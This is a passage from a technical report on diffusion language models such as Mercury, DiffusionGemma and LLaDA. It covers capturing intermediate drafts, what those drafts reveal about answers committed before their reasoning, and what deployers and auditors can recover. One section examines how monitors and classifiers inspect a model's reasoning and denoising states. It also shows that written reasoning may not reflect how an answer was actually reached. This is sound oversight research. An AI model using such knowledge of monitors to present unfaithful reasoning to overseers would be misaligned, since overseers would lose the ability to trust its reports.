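number of passes ≈ k · C

time between drafts ≈ T / C ≈ k · τ

The customer can measure *C* and *T* but not *k*. If each draft comes from a real pass, there are therefore at least as many passes as drafts. A pass also takes no longer than the time between drafts.

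At the 1,068 tokens per second that Inception reports for Mercury 3, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.94 seconds. If each pass took 5 to 13.3 milliseconds and the server sent every draft, the customer would receive about 70 to 187 drafts. Receiving 94 would mean one every 10 milliseconds, with about 11 new tokens each, which is plausible for a single pass. Receiving only 19 would mean one every 49 milliseconds, with about 53 new tokens each, well above DiffusionGemma's average of about 20. That would be evidence that the server was skipping passes, but not proof, because Mercury 3's passes could be slower and produce more tokens each.

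The server might also send drafts at fixed intervals, for instance every 50 milliseconds, to create a smooth animation. Longer prompts make each pass slower, so the time between drafts should increase with prompt length if the server sends drafts as passes finish. If it stays constant, a timer is probably controlling the stream.

The last interval in each block may show whether the server sends a draft after every pass. Suppose each pass takes 5 milliseconds and the server sends every third draft, plus the finished block. For a block that takes 11 passes, it sends text after passes 3, 6, 9 and 11, so the intervals are 15 milliseconds except for the last, which is 10. Over many blocks, the last intervals would cluster at 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds. If the server sent every draft, they would all be about 5 milliseconds.

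Variable internet delays could hide these clusters. Counting drafts is more reliable than timing them, because the connection delivers every chunk in order even if a delay makes several arrive together. The program therefore has to count the messages in the stream, not the number of times data arrives.

The intermediate texts could show the block size. If the first 250 or so tokens stop changing, then the next 250, and so on, the model is probably working in blocks of about that length. The number of drafts that appear while a block is changing gives the minimum number of passes for that block. This works only if each draft includes the unfinished block, which Inception's description implies.

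The customer should repeat the test with ordinary streaming. If answers take clearly longer in diffusing mode, sending the drafts slows the system down, and the measured intervals don't represent normal use. Without a documented seed, the two sets of answers won't match word for word, but comparing their average length and quality could show whether diffusing mode changes more than the display.

Two further runs would cover reasoning and tool calls. In the first, the customer sets the reasoning effort to high and checks whether the reasoning appears in the drafts. If the API reports 3,000 reasoning tokens but no draft contains any reasoning, the API hides that part of the process. In the second, the customer requires the model to call a tool and looks at how the arguments arrive. The API would be sending finished pieces if the arguments grow from chunk to chunk, or drafts if each chunk contains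 a complete but different version.

Nobody seems to have published results from a test like this. Even a careful test would leave some doubt about *k*. Inception could remove that doubt by adding a pass number to each chunk.

### Mercury's other endpoints and resellers

Diffusing mode is part of the chat service. Inception also has two services for programming tools, both of which use the Mercury Edit 2 model. One fills in code between two existing passages (Inception Labs, *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion*), and the other suggests changes to a file (Inception Labs, *Create a code edit completion*).

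| Service | Streaming | `diffusing` | Controls on randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | Yes | Temperature from 0.5 to 1 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Yes | Not listed | Choice limited to the *k* most likely tokens, with *k* as low as 1 |
| Code edit | No | Not listed | Temperature from 0 to 2 |

The two services without drafts offer more control over randomness. Setting the temperature to zero, or limiting each choice to one token, should make the model choose the most likely token each time. But if Mercury starts from random tokens, the starting text could still vary between requests. The fill-in service might accept `diffusing` as an unlisted parameter, but the parameter can't work for code edits because that service doesn't stream. A programmer who uses Mercury's edit suggestions in an editor such as Zed therefore receives only the finished suggestion.

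Many customers reach Mercury through another company's software, which may not pass on the drafts. LiteLLM, a library and gateway for many companies' models, passes the `diffusing` parameter to Inception's chat API, according to its documentation. The standard parameters it lists as supported for Mercury include neither a seed nor log probabilities, and Inception's own list also omits both.

It is less clear whether the companies that resell access support diffusing mode. Vercel offers Mercury 2 through its own software kit and three request formats, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. These formats normally build an answer from pieces, so Vercel's gateway would need special handling for chunks that replace earlier text. Inception Labs announced that Mercury 2 was available on Baseten, and Birnbaum listed OpenRouter as a source of Mercury Coder. But a company can offer these models and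 accept OpenAI's format without supporting diffusing mode, because `diffusing` is Inception's own addition to that format.

A customer can check whether the option works through a reseller by sending it and seeing whether each chunk repeats and revises the text so far. If the chunks only add new text, the reseller has probably dropped the option. A reseller might also host Mercury on its own servers with different software, so the results of testing Inception's API wouldn't necessarily apply there.

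### The Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion demos

Google and ByteDance released their models as web demos without a public API. Willison's trial of the Gemini Diffusion demo produced a chat app and a speed reading, but neither shows whether the demo displayed unfinished text. The best public example of the model's drafts is the arithmetic problem in O'Donoghue's talk, so Google's team could evidently record the text after individual passes. But O'Donoghue chose what to show, and people outside Google had no documented way to collect their own examples.

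ByteDance's announcement of Seed Diffusion likewise offers no way to request drafts or store them automatically.

An animation in either demo would be weak evidence of how the model generated its answer, because a web page can receive a finished text and then reveal it in any order or at any speed. Someone with access to a working demo could check this with most browsers' developer tools, which show the data the page receives. If each word arrives only once, in its final form, the page itself is creating any scrambled text on the screen. A series of changing texts would mean that the page is displaying drafts sent by the server, though these wouldn't include the model's probabilities unless the server sent those too.

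### What DiffusionGemma's software can return

An operator running DiffusionGemma isn't limited to what an API provides. The published sampler requires the software to calculate the following values in each pass.

| Value | Amount per pass |
|---|---|
| Canvas at the start of the pass | 256 tokens |
| Scores for all possible tokens | About 67 million numbers |
| Prediction (the highest-scoring token at each position) | 256 tokens |
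| Entropy at each position | 256 numbers |
| Positions that the sampler accepts | 256 yes-or-no values |
| Canvas for the next pass | 256 tokens |

With SGLang, users receive only the prediction from the last pass of each canvas. It is safest to assume the same of Hugging Face's Transformers library and of vLLM, another program for running models on servers, unless the installed version has an option for intermediate text. An operator of any of these programs can get the earlier predictions by changing the code that runs the passes, without changing the weights. Engels and colleagues examined what the released model carries from one pass to the next, which shows that researchers can extract even the parts of its state that never appear as text.

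The added code should save its values after the sampler has chosen which positions to accept and before the next pass begins. It has to copy them because many programs reuse the same memory for each new canvas, and a log that only pointed to that memory would show the last canvas 12 times. If the server handles several requests at once, each entry also needs a request number, a canvas number and a pass number.

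The prediction, the entropies and the two canvases take up only a few kilobytes per pass, but the full scores take up about 134 megabytes if each number takes two bytes. Moving the scores off the GPU at 50 gigabytes per second would take about 2.7 milliseconds, or about a fifth of the length of a pass. An operator could avoid most of this delay by saving only the ten most likely tokens at each position.

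Whoever runs the model controls access to the intermediate text. A customer who uses DiffusionGemma through a hosting company may receive only the finished answer, even though the code is published, because the host decides what its API returns.

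## What intermediate text can tell an observer about the answer

Snapshots are worth keeping only if they contain something the finished answer doesn't. One view is that they show abandoned drafts and early commitments, such as a conclusion the model fixed before it wrote the reasoning for it. The opposing view is that they mostly record how the sampler filled in the text, because the network chooses the answer within a pass, perhaps before any readable text appears.

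Most of the evidence comes from LLaDA and Dream, two families of open masked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers usually run them slowly, at one or two tokens per pass. LLaDA's usual sampler permanently keeps the highest-confidence predictions and masks the others again. As with DiffusionGemma, each pass produces both a full prediction and a canvas, which here holds only the kept tokens. Several studies examine the full predictions, which a snapshot of the canvas wouldn't contain.

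### Early answers

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how soon the correct answer appears in LLaDA-8B's predictions. They gave the model GSM8K problems and a canvas of 256 positions, then recorded the first pass in which the predicted answer was correct. They counted only the problems that the model eventually got right.

| Sampler | Right answer predicted in the first quarter of passes | In the first half |
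|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Same, with "Answer:" added as a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The abstract's 97% figure comes from the random order. That setting differs from the first row in both block size and order, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Block size probably matters a lot, because a worked solution usually ends with its answer, and with blocks of 32 the sampler hasn't reached the end by the halfway point. With random order, about half the tokens across the whole text are in place by then, often including the answer. DiffusionGemma accepts its most certain tokens first, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to fast systems.

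The prediction may also change again after it first matches the correct answer, and an observer who doesn't have that answer wouldn't recognise the match. Li and colleagues therefore built a stopping rule, Prophet, that doesn't need the correct answer. It compares the network's two highest scores at each answer position and ends generation once the average gap is large enough. On GSM8K it stopped after about 160 of 256 passes and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. On HumanEval's programming tasks it reduced the number of passes by only about a sixth. Prophet needs the network's scores, which Mercury's documented API doesn't return.

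### Lost answers

A model can also predict the correct answer partway through and then replace it with a wrong one. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, had LLaDA-8B write 128-token solutions to GSM8K problems in 64 passes and checked the full prediction after each pass. The final answer was right for 68.5% of the problems, but at least one of the 64 predictions was right for 80.5%. In one example, the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at pass 55 and finished with 2.

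The gap of 12 percentage points overstates what an observer could recover, because a lucky guess that lasts one pass counts as a success. Wang and colleagues also chose the answer by a weighted vote over all the passes, which needs no answer key, but this raised accuracy by only 1.5% on average across their benchmarks. Most of the lost correct answers evidently don't stand out from the wrong ones around them.

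How much the answer changes is a more useful signal. Wang and colleagues group the intermediate answers by meaning and calculate

temporal semantic entropy = −Σₖ Pₖ · log Pₖ

where Pₖ is the combined weight of all the answers with meaning *k*. If all 64 answers agree, the result is zero. If each pass has equal weight and 48 predictions give 25 while 16 give 2, it is about 0.56. Problems that the model ended up getting right had lower values on average.

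Wang and colleagues then used stability as a training reward, and accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, rose by 24.7% on average. But once a developer has trained a model to keep its answer steady, a steady series of drafts gives an observer weaker evidence that the answer is right.

An observer who kept only LLaDA's canvases would see almost none of these lost answers, because the sampler never changes a token once it's on the canvas. DiffusionGemma can revise its canvas. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the leading prediction was 9. Over the next three steps the model completed its reasoning and changed the answer to 8. Eight is correct (the squares of 21 to 28), and the count is nine only if 400 itself is included, so an observer who saw the draft could guess that the model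 had at first counted 400.

Engels and colleagues also saw cases where the model produced an answer early and kept it even though the later reasoning supported a different one. An answer that never changes in the snapshots may therefore still be wrong.

### Answers fixed before their reasoning

*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each token became permanent in LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. In the main experiments, the models filled 512 positions in 512 passes. The researchers call a response answer-first if its final answer becomes permanent before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text.

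On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through the run, while the median reasoning token committed at 50%. About 77% of the reasoning positions committed after the answer. LLaDA carries only the text on its canvas from one pass to the next, so the reasoning committed after the answer can't have contributed to it. A reader can't tell this from the final solution, which reads like an ordinary derivation.

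This is the best evidence for the first view, and early commitment was also a warning sign. Yeom and colleagues compared the unrestricted sampler with one that could commit tokens only within 16 positions of the first remaining mask. On 1,069 GSM8K questions with an instruction to think step by step, the restriction raised accuracy from 74.3% to 83.2%. With a simpler instruction that specified only the answer format, it corrected 59.5% of the errors in answer-first responses but only 16.4% of those in other responses.

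The pattern depends on the model and the canvas length. On a canvas of 1,024 positions, the share of LLaDA-8B's reasoning that committed after the answer fell to 2%. For Dream-7B, it was 1 or 2% at every canvas length. Dream started out as an autoregressive model, which may explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and data. The restriction also made no measurable difference on two sets of programming tasks, where a function has no separate final answer that could commit before its explanation.

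DiffusionGemma also writes code out of order. In an example from Engels and colleagues, it wrote the function name and the main loop first, then filled in the variables and comments nearer the top of the function. They saw the same pattern with many coding prompts.

### How much of the order comes from the sampler

The order in which tokens commit depends on the sampler as well as the network. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA with two samplers on problems that require a calculation using a few numbers hidden in distracting text. They prompted the model to print the answer before the reasoning. The table gives the average pass, out of 256, by which the whole answer was visible.

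| Calculation | Strictly left to right | Most confident tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

Both columns use the same network, but someone who saw only the left-to-right snapshots would conclude that the model settles every answer at about the same time. The second sampler's order reflects the network's confidence, because the sampler puts off tokens with low confidence. The network's average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 for the easiest calculation to 0.55 for the hardest.

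But a late answer isn't necessarily well considered. When Yu and colleagues compared the timing of right and wrong answers, only one answer in the group for the hardest calculation was right. Yeom and colleagues found that answers to competition problems were often committed early, even though the problems were hard. A confidence-based sampler delays an answer only if the network is unsure of it, and a network can be confident and wrong.

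Minor settings can also change the order in which a model commits its tokens. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces one GSM8K problem on a 256-position canvas with one token per pass. With blocks of 32, LLaDA committed its tokens from left to right. Without blocks, the same rule filled in the text around stretches of arithmetic before the arithmetic itself. In another configuration, a change to the sampling settings made the canvas fill from right to left, because the model was most certain about the end-of-text tokens. The only other content was three tokens of a cut-off answer.

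End markers affect measurements of DiffusionGemma too. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, correlated each token's position with the pass in which the sampler first accepted it. A correlation of 1 means the sampler accepted tokens strictly from left to right, 0 means no relation and −1 means right to left. The correlation was about −0.9 with the padding after the end of the answer included. Without the padding, it was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, so the sampler has a moderate tendency to accept the answer's tokens from left to right.

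Even this padding can show roughly how long the answer will be. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, most of the words were still undecided after the first pass, but the model already predicted padding for every position beyond about 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

### Was the answer settled before the text appeared?

In the most informative experiment on this question, Yeom and colleagues interfered with the sampler. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. The canvas had 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter.

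Without intervention, LLaDA-8B committed the answer letter about 2% of the way through (around pass 6 of 281), and Dream-7B about 0.7% of the way through (around pass 2). Only a few reasoning tokens could have been on the canvas by then, yet LLaDA-8B was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. In most cases, then, the network could choose correctly from the question with almost no written reasoning. This supports the second view, although the correct option was easier to pick out because the wrong ones came from other questions rather than from likely mistakes in the calculation.

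The researchers then kept the answer position closed until pass 140. As a control, they instead delayed a reasoning token that would have committed at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying the other token in all three models. In LLaDA-8B, the delay turned 4.5% of answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The correctness of the remaining 94% was the same whether the model fixed its answer almost at once or after 140 passes. In Dream-7B, the delay turned 18.0% of answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong.

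These changes must have come from the intermediate text, because neither model carries anything else from pass to pass. The network could choose a different letter only because the sampler had added tokens in the meantime. Both views are therefore partly right, since the network chooses inside a pass, where no snapshot can capture the choice, but earlier passes can influence it only through the text on the canvas. In about one case in 18 for LLaDA-8B and one in five for Dream-7B, that influence decided whether the model got the answer right in this task.

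*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that the text on the canvas affects what a model predicts. The researchers modified a model's weights to change a fact it states. An edit tuned only on a fully masked canvas could stop working once some of the target words were visible. They corrected this by also tuning the edit on partly filled canvases. A model may therefore write something different from what it predicts on an empty canvas.

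Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma also carries a blend of likely tokens, called the self-conditioning signal, from one pass to the next. Engels and colleagues tested whether anything unreadable in this signal mattered by reducing it to either the eight most likely tokens at each position or the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on their mathematics, science and programming tests.

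They also examined which tokens the signal contained, using 800 real user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, even in the earliest passes, more than 85% of the tokens were the same as or similar to a word within ten places of that position in the finished text. DiffusionGemma's longest stretch of computation without a readable stage is about 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 if people can read the signal, and up to 28.6 times if they can't.

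These results favour the first view, but they apply to a record that contains more than the canvas, including candidates that never appear in a text snapshot. Before nine squares appeared as an answer in the earlier example, the model gave one-digit and two-digit answers about equal probability. A text snapshot would have shown only one of the two.

Sometimes the intermediate text contains a step that is missing from the answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, worked out the following terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The researchers describe the 3 as causally necessary, but their evidence is the order of events. They don't report blocking the 3 to see whether the later terms would go wrong.

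A more direct test would be to replace a number in a draft with a wrong one, let generation continue and check whether the answer changes to match. Neither the delay experiment nor the test of DiffusionGemma's signal does this. Both show that information passes through the intermediate tokens, but not that the model uses those tokens the way a human reader would.

### Monitoring an answer as it forms

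A monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks a model's output for signs of trouble. Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on tests of whether a monitor can work out how a model reached its answer, and the two did about equally well. The monitor read only the finished reasoning and answer. The researchers leave open whether it would do better with intermediate tokens, which they note would make its input much longer and more expensive. They also leave open whether monitoring works as well when all the reasoning fits into one canvas, since the responses they tested ran over many canvases, which the model writes in order.

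*D²-Monitor* (2026) trains a simple classifier to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones using the network's internal values across the denoising steps instead of the intermediate text. This makes sense if the important decisions happen inside a pass, but only someone who runs the model can do it.

The sampler's confidence is another possible signal. Asaria and colleagues tested it on DiffusionGemma with 20 prompts per task and five runs of each. On GSM8K, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time. All the answers in the most confident third were right, compared with 62% in the least confident third. On factual questions, the figure for the same pairwise comparison was 47%, no better than chance, though the model made only nine errors on those questions. Confidence may help to flag doubtful calculations, but it would not have been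 useful for finding the factual errors in this test.

### What fewer passes do to these signals

Fewer passes produce fewer snapshots, but a small number of snapshots doesn't by itself show that the model made fewer changes. An operator who saves only every twentieth snapshot of a 256-pass run loses detail from the record without affecting how the text was generated. A model that needs only 13 passes generates the text differently, and it may abandon fewer answers along the way.

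When the sampler accepts several tokens together, their order is lost. Asaria and colleagues measured this kind of loss directly. They recorded 100 generations for each of six tasks.

| Task | Content tokens first accepted per pass | Pairs of tokens first accepted in the same pass |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 28% |
| HumanEval (completing code) | 23.0 | 49% |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 19.8 | 19% |
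| Short factual questions | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON (structured data) | 8.5 | 72% |

The last column would be zero for every task if the model generated one token per pass. Much of the loss follows from the number of passes alone. Open-ended requests took 17.1 passes on average, so the figure would be about 6% if tokens arrived evenly. Factual questions took 3.3 passes, which would give roughly 30%. The measured values are higher, at 11% and 50%, because the tokens arrive in bursts.

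Revisions were still common at this speed. In 600 generations, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 cases in which the sampler took back a position it had accepted, and only 220 of the generations had none. The count doesn't show how many of these reversals changed the text's meaning.

Li and colleagues provide a small test of distillation. They trained a LLaDA student to work in 128 passes where its teacher used 256, then added Prophet to both. The teacher stopped after about 160 passes and the student after 79, about 62% of the maximum in each case. The student's answers therefore still settled well before the end, and halving the passes halved the number of snapshots without measurably weakening this signal. But the student produces only two tokens per pass, far fewer than DiffusionGemma's 20.

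Aggressive parallel decoding had a larger effect. Fast-dLLM, which commits every token above a confidence threshold and caches earlier results, made LLaDA 6.82 times as fast, and adding Prophet raised the speed-up to 7.66 times. Prophet saves about 39% of the work on its own but saved only about 11% on top of Fast-dLLM, probably because Fast-dLLM commits confident tokens straight away, which leaves few passes between the moment the answer settles and the end of the run. An observer would then have much less time in which the answer was stable but the text unfinished.

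Neither test measures what happens to lost answers. To find out, researchers would have to generate answers to the same questions with many passes and with few, and compare how often a correct answer disappears. They would also need to thin the longer records to the same number of snapshots as the shorter ones, so that the extra snapshots didn't distort the result.

### From slow open models to fast commercial ones

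LLaDA run in fewer passes is not an adequate stand-in for a commercial model, because its drafts would mostly show a model failing at a speed it wasn't trained for. When Li and colleagues limited it to 16 passes for 256 positions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.1% to 7.7%. DiffusionGemma produces slightly more tokens per pass without such a drop because Google trained it to.

DiffusionGemma is therefore the best available guide to fast systems. The experiments on it confirm that answers can still change over a handful of passes and that a draft can contain a step missing from the final text. Engels and colleagues report case studies and list the frequency of these behaviours as an open question.

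The findings probably apply in part to Gemini Diffusion, since it also revised its answer in O'Donoghue's arithmetic example. The results on committing to the answer first are less relevant to Seed Diffusion, because ByteDance trained it on code, where Yeom and colleagues found no benefit from restricting the generation order. ByteDance also trained it on selected generation orders and rewarded large jumps between snapshots, so its trajectories may look quite different from LLaDA's.

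There appears to be no published study of Mercury's own drafts. Its type of noise and its rule for choosing tokens are undisclosed, and the experiments on LLaDA show that the order in which tokens appear depends heavily on such choices. Anyone collecting drafts through the API would first have to establish whether the drafts contain the network's full predictions or only the tokens the sampler has kept. If they contain only kept tokens, and the sampler never changes those tokens, the drafts would show almost no abandoned answers, however often the network changed its prediction.

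## What a deployer or an auditor could recover

Suppose a dental clinic uses Mercury to answer messages, and it sends a patient the wrong appointment time, six instead of seven. A week later, someone wants to know whether an earlier draft of the message had the right time. If the clinic saved the drafts as they arrived, that person can check. Otherwise, they will probably never find out, even with full access to the same service.

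The clinic in this example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An auditor examines the system independently. How they access the model determines what they can learn about it.

### What each position can capture

The table covers five positions and the eight items of a full behavioural record. "Documented" means public documentation or code shows how to get the item. "Unconfirmed" means the item may be obtainable, but no public source confirms it. "Unavailable" means there is no known way to get it. All entries assume that the person starts recording before the model starts generating text.

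| Item | Customer of Inception's API | Customer of a reseller | Company with a private copy of Mercury | Auditor with Inception's cooperation | User of DiffusionGemma's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Snapshots | Documented, but perhaps not for every pass | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented through the API; full set unconfirmed | Documented |
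| Commitment times | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
| Model confidence | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
| Rejected candidates | Unconfirmed if they appeared in a draft; otherwise unavailable | Same | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
| Reasoning text | Summary documented; full text unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
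| Sampler settings and seed | Temperature documented; the rest unavailable | Unavailable, apart from any temperature setting | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
| Model version | Product name only | Product name, sometimes with a version number | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |

**Inception's own API.** A direct customer can save drafts by turning on the `diffusing` option. The customer would also need to store the request to keep a record of the prompt and temperature, because the documented response doesn't repeat them. The response includes an ID that the customer could quote when asking Inception Labs about a particular answer.

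**Resellers.** Some intermediaries, such as LiteLLM, are only software that passes requests along, and a company that uses one with its own Inception key is close to being a direct customer. It is less certain what a customer could recover through an actual reseller. OpenRouter's page for Mercury 2.5 describes a single host that receives every request directly, but it doesn't mention the option. Microsoft's Azure listing for Mercury 2 refers to many tuning options without naming them. It gives a version number, which Inception's API doesn't, but the number may identify the listing rather than the exact weights.

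It is unclear whether companies can install Mercury on their own servers. At Mercury's launch, Maginative's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury, the First Commercial Diffusion-Based Language Model* described on-premise installation as available, while *Text Generation by Diffusion* described it as still in development. *Mercury in Production*, Inception's page for business customers, lists the company's API, two cloud platforms and model routers such as OpenRouter, but not on-premise installation. Elsewhere on its site, Inception offers "private deployments" without explaining what they include.

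The best-documented version runs in Amazon's cloud. According to an Amazon announcement reposted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Mercury foundation models from Inception Labs are now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), customers can run Mercury in their own virtual private cloud, an isolated network within Amazon's data centres. They can also read the container logs, the messages that the packaged software writes as it runs. Inception decides what goes into those logs, and the announcement doesn't mention passes or drafts. A company can therefore control the machine without being able to see what the sampler does.

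A private copy still has advantages for an investigator. Its version should stay the same until someone updates it, and it doesn't share GPUs with other customers. Inception also offers custom terms, so a large customer could ask for a contract that includes a log of seeds and passes.

With Inception's help, an auditor could have the engine record every pass, which would show whether the API sends every draft and whether generation starts from masks or random tokens. The auditor still couldn't recover a trajectory that nobody recorded. Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion have neither a public API nor public weights, so an auditor needs their developers' cooperation to get a reliable record of the sampler's steps.

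An auditor would also have to check that the developer's records are genuine. The auditor could compare them with drafts that customers saved independently, or the developer could send a cryptographic hash of the trajectory with each answer. The hash would take up about 32 bytes and reveal nothing about the drafts, but if someone altered the stored record, the hash would no longer match.

**Open weights.** A user of DiffusionGemma can capture every item by modifying the published sampler. According to Google DeepMind, a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. But quantisation slightly changes the model's probabilities, so an auditor who uses a quantised copy to investigate an answer from the full-precision model may see a different trajectory, even if the two models are almost equally accurate.

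### Why sending the request again isn't a replay

A clinic that didn't save its drafts could resend the same request with `diffusing` turned on, but the drafts it received would come from a new generation.

The clinic can't repeat the original random draws without a seed, and it can't remove the randomness because the temperature can't go below 0.5.

In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A choice between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% becomes

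0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

for the likelier word and 16% for the other. Two separate runs then choose the same word with a probability of 0.84² + 0.16², or about 74%. If an answer contains 20 independent choices like this, two runs agree on all of them about once in 440 attempts. Mercury may apply temperature differently, and choices in real text affect each other, but a long answer is unlikely to come out the same twice.

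Even an identical answer wouldn't prove that the model had generated the tokens in the same order. The sampler can fill in the eight-token bakery sentence over three passes in 5,796 different ways without revising any token.

A seed alone might not be enough, because the number of passes may vary with the load on Mercury's servers. The clinic would also need the engine's original settings and the same model, but Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) allow the company to change or discontinue any part of its services.

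The clinic can still learn what the model tends to do by repeating the request. If it sends the request 100 times and the time changes from seven to six in 30 of the trajectories, that is good evidence of a recurring fault, though it doesn't show that the fault occurred in the patient's case. If the change never appears in 100 independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 3%, assuming the model and settings haven't changed since the original answer.

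DiffusionGemma's operator can try to rerun a generation with the saved seed, settings, software and weights. The rerun may still fail to reproduce the original text on different hardware or if the batch contains different requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, so the network's scores can differ slightly between runs.

This usually doesn't change the text, but the sampler uses cut-offs, and a tiny change can move a value across one. If the sum of the entropies ranked above a position is 0.0999999 in one run and 0.1000001 in another, the sampler accepts that position in the first run and fills it with noise in the second. The network then receives a different canvas in the next pass, and the trajectories may continue to diverge. An operator who saved the canvases as well as the seed can find the pass where the replay diverged.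 With only the seed and the final answer, the operator might not notice that two runs reached the same text by different routes.

### What Inception and resellers keep

A lost trajectory could still exist if someone else stored it. Inception's terms, effective 1 September 2025, give no retention period. They let Inception use customers' prompts and other submissions to run the service, meet legal requirements, enforce the terms and train models. Customers can opt out of training in their account settings.

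The terms don't mention drafts or other intermediate states. They define outputs as responses to prompts, which could include drafts that the API sends to a customer. That definition is harder to apply to drafts that never leave Inception's servers. The training licence covers what customers submit and doesn't mention outputs.

Inception's terms refer to its separate privacy policy for information about former customers. Under the terms, closing an account may destroy the content associated with it, so a deployer that needs its records should keep its own copies.

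Business customers can get stronger privacy terms. On its enterprise page, Inception promises not to train on their data and offers configurable retention and caching. It also offers modes without prompt logging or retention, "as applicable". It doesn't state a default retention period there, or whether these settings cover drafts.

Privacy settings can conflict with later investigation. A clinic whose prompts contain patient data has good reason to choose a mode without data retention, but Inception then couldn't help it reconstruct an old answer. If the clinic saves the drafts itself, it has to protect them as carefully as the final text, because a draft might contain another patient's name that the model removed before it finished.

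The standard terms may also restrict what customers can store or test. They allow customers to use and reproduce outputs, but forbid them to copy or store "any significant portion of the Content", which covers text and data available through the service. Read literally, this ban might cover a large archive of drafts. The specific permission for outputs probably takes precedence, but the wording is unclear, so a deployer should ask Inception to confirm this.

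Another clause forbids reverse engineering and attempts to obtain "underlying ideas or information" relating to the services. Timing the drafts to estimate the number of passes might count as such an attempt. An independent auditor would be safer with written permission.

When a customer uses a reseller, the reseller's data policy applies as well as the host's. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* states that the company doesn't retain prompts unless the customer opts in. It considers temporary in-memory caching of prompts compatible with zero retention. OpenRouter also sorts the companies that host models by how they handle data: some store nothing routinely after processing, some keep prompts and responses only to prevent abuse, and others keep them for a stated period and may train on them. If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes that the host keeps the data and trains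 on it.

OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the latency. This metadata can remain after the text is gone, but the latency gives at best an upper limit on the number of passes, and none of the metadata shows what any draft contained.

### How much space a trajectory takes

Storage isn't a good reason to discard the drafts. Suppose a model like DiffusionGemma writes a 1,000-token answer in four blocks of 256 positions, with 13 passes per block, for a total of 52 snapshots. The table gives the size of the record for one answer and for 10,000 answers a day over six months (183 days).

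| What the operator saves | Calculation for one answer | One answer | 10,000 a day for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current block after each pass | 52 × 256 × 4 bytes | 53 KB | 97 GB |
| All 1,024 positions after each pass | 52 × 1,024 × 4 bytes | 213 KB | 390 GB |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at each position in the current block | 52 × 256 × 20 × 6 bytes | 1.6 MB | 2.9 TB |
| Every probability in the current block | 52 × 256 × 262,144 × 2 bytes | 7.0 GB | 12.8 PB |

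Four bytes are enough to store a token's number in the vocabulary, and an English token stored as text also averages about four bytes. The third row adds two bytes for each candidate's probability. Saving all 1,024 positions after every pass is wasteful because finished blocks don't change and later blocks haven't started. The operator can save only the current block after each pass and add the finished blocks afterwards.

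The last row depends on vocabulary size. Google gives about 262,000 tokens for DiffusionGemma, and the calculation uses 262,144 (2¹⁸), which rounds to that figure. A difference of a few hundred tokens would barely change the total. Mercury's vocabulary size isn't public, so the same calculation for Mercury would be a guess.

When DiffusionGemma writes out its reasoning, it averages about 4,000 tokens per answer on Google's benchmarks, which would make each record roughly four times as large. A record of the top 20 candidates would still take up only about 6.4 MB.

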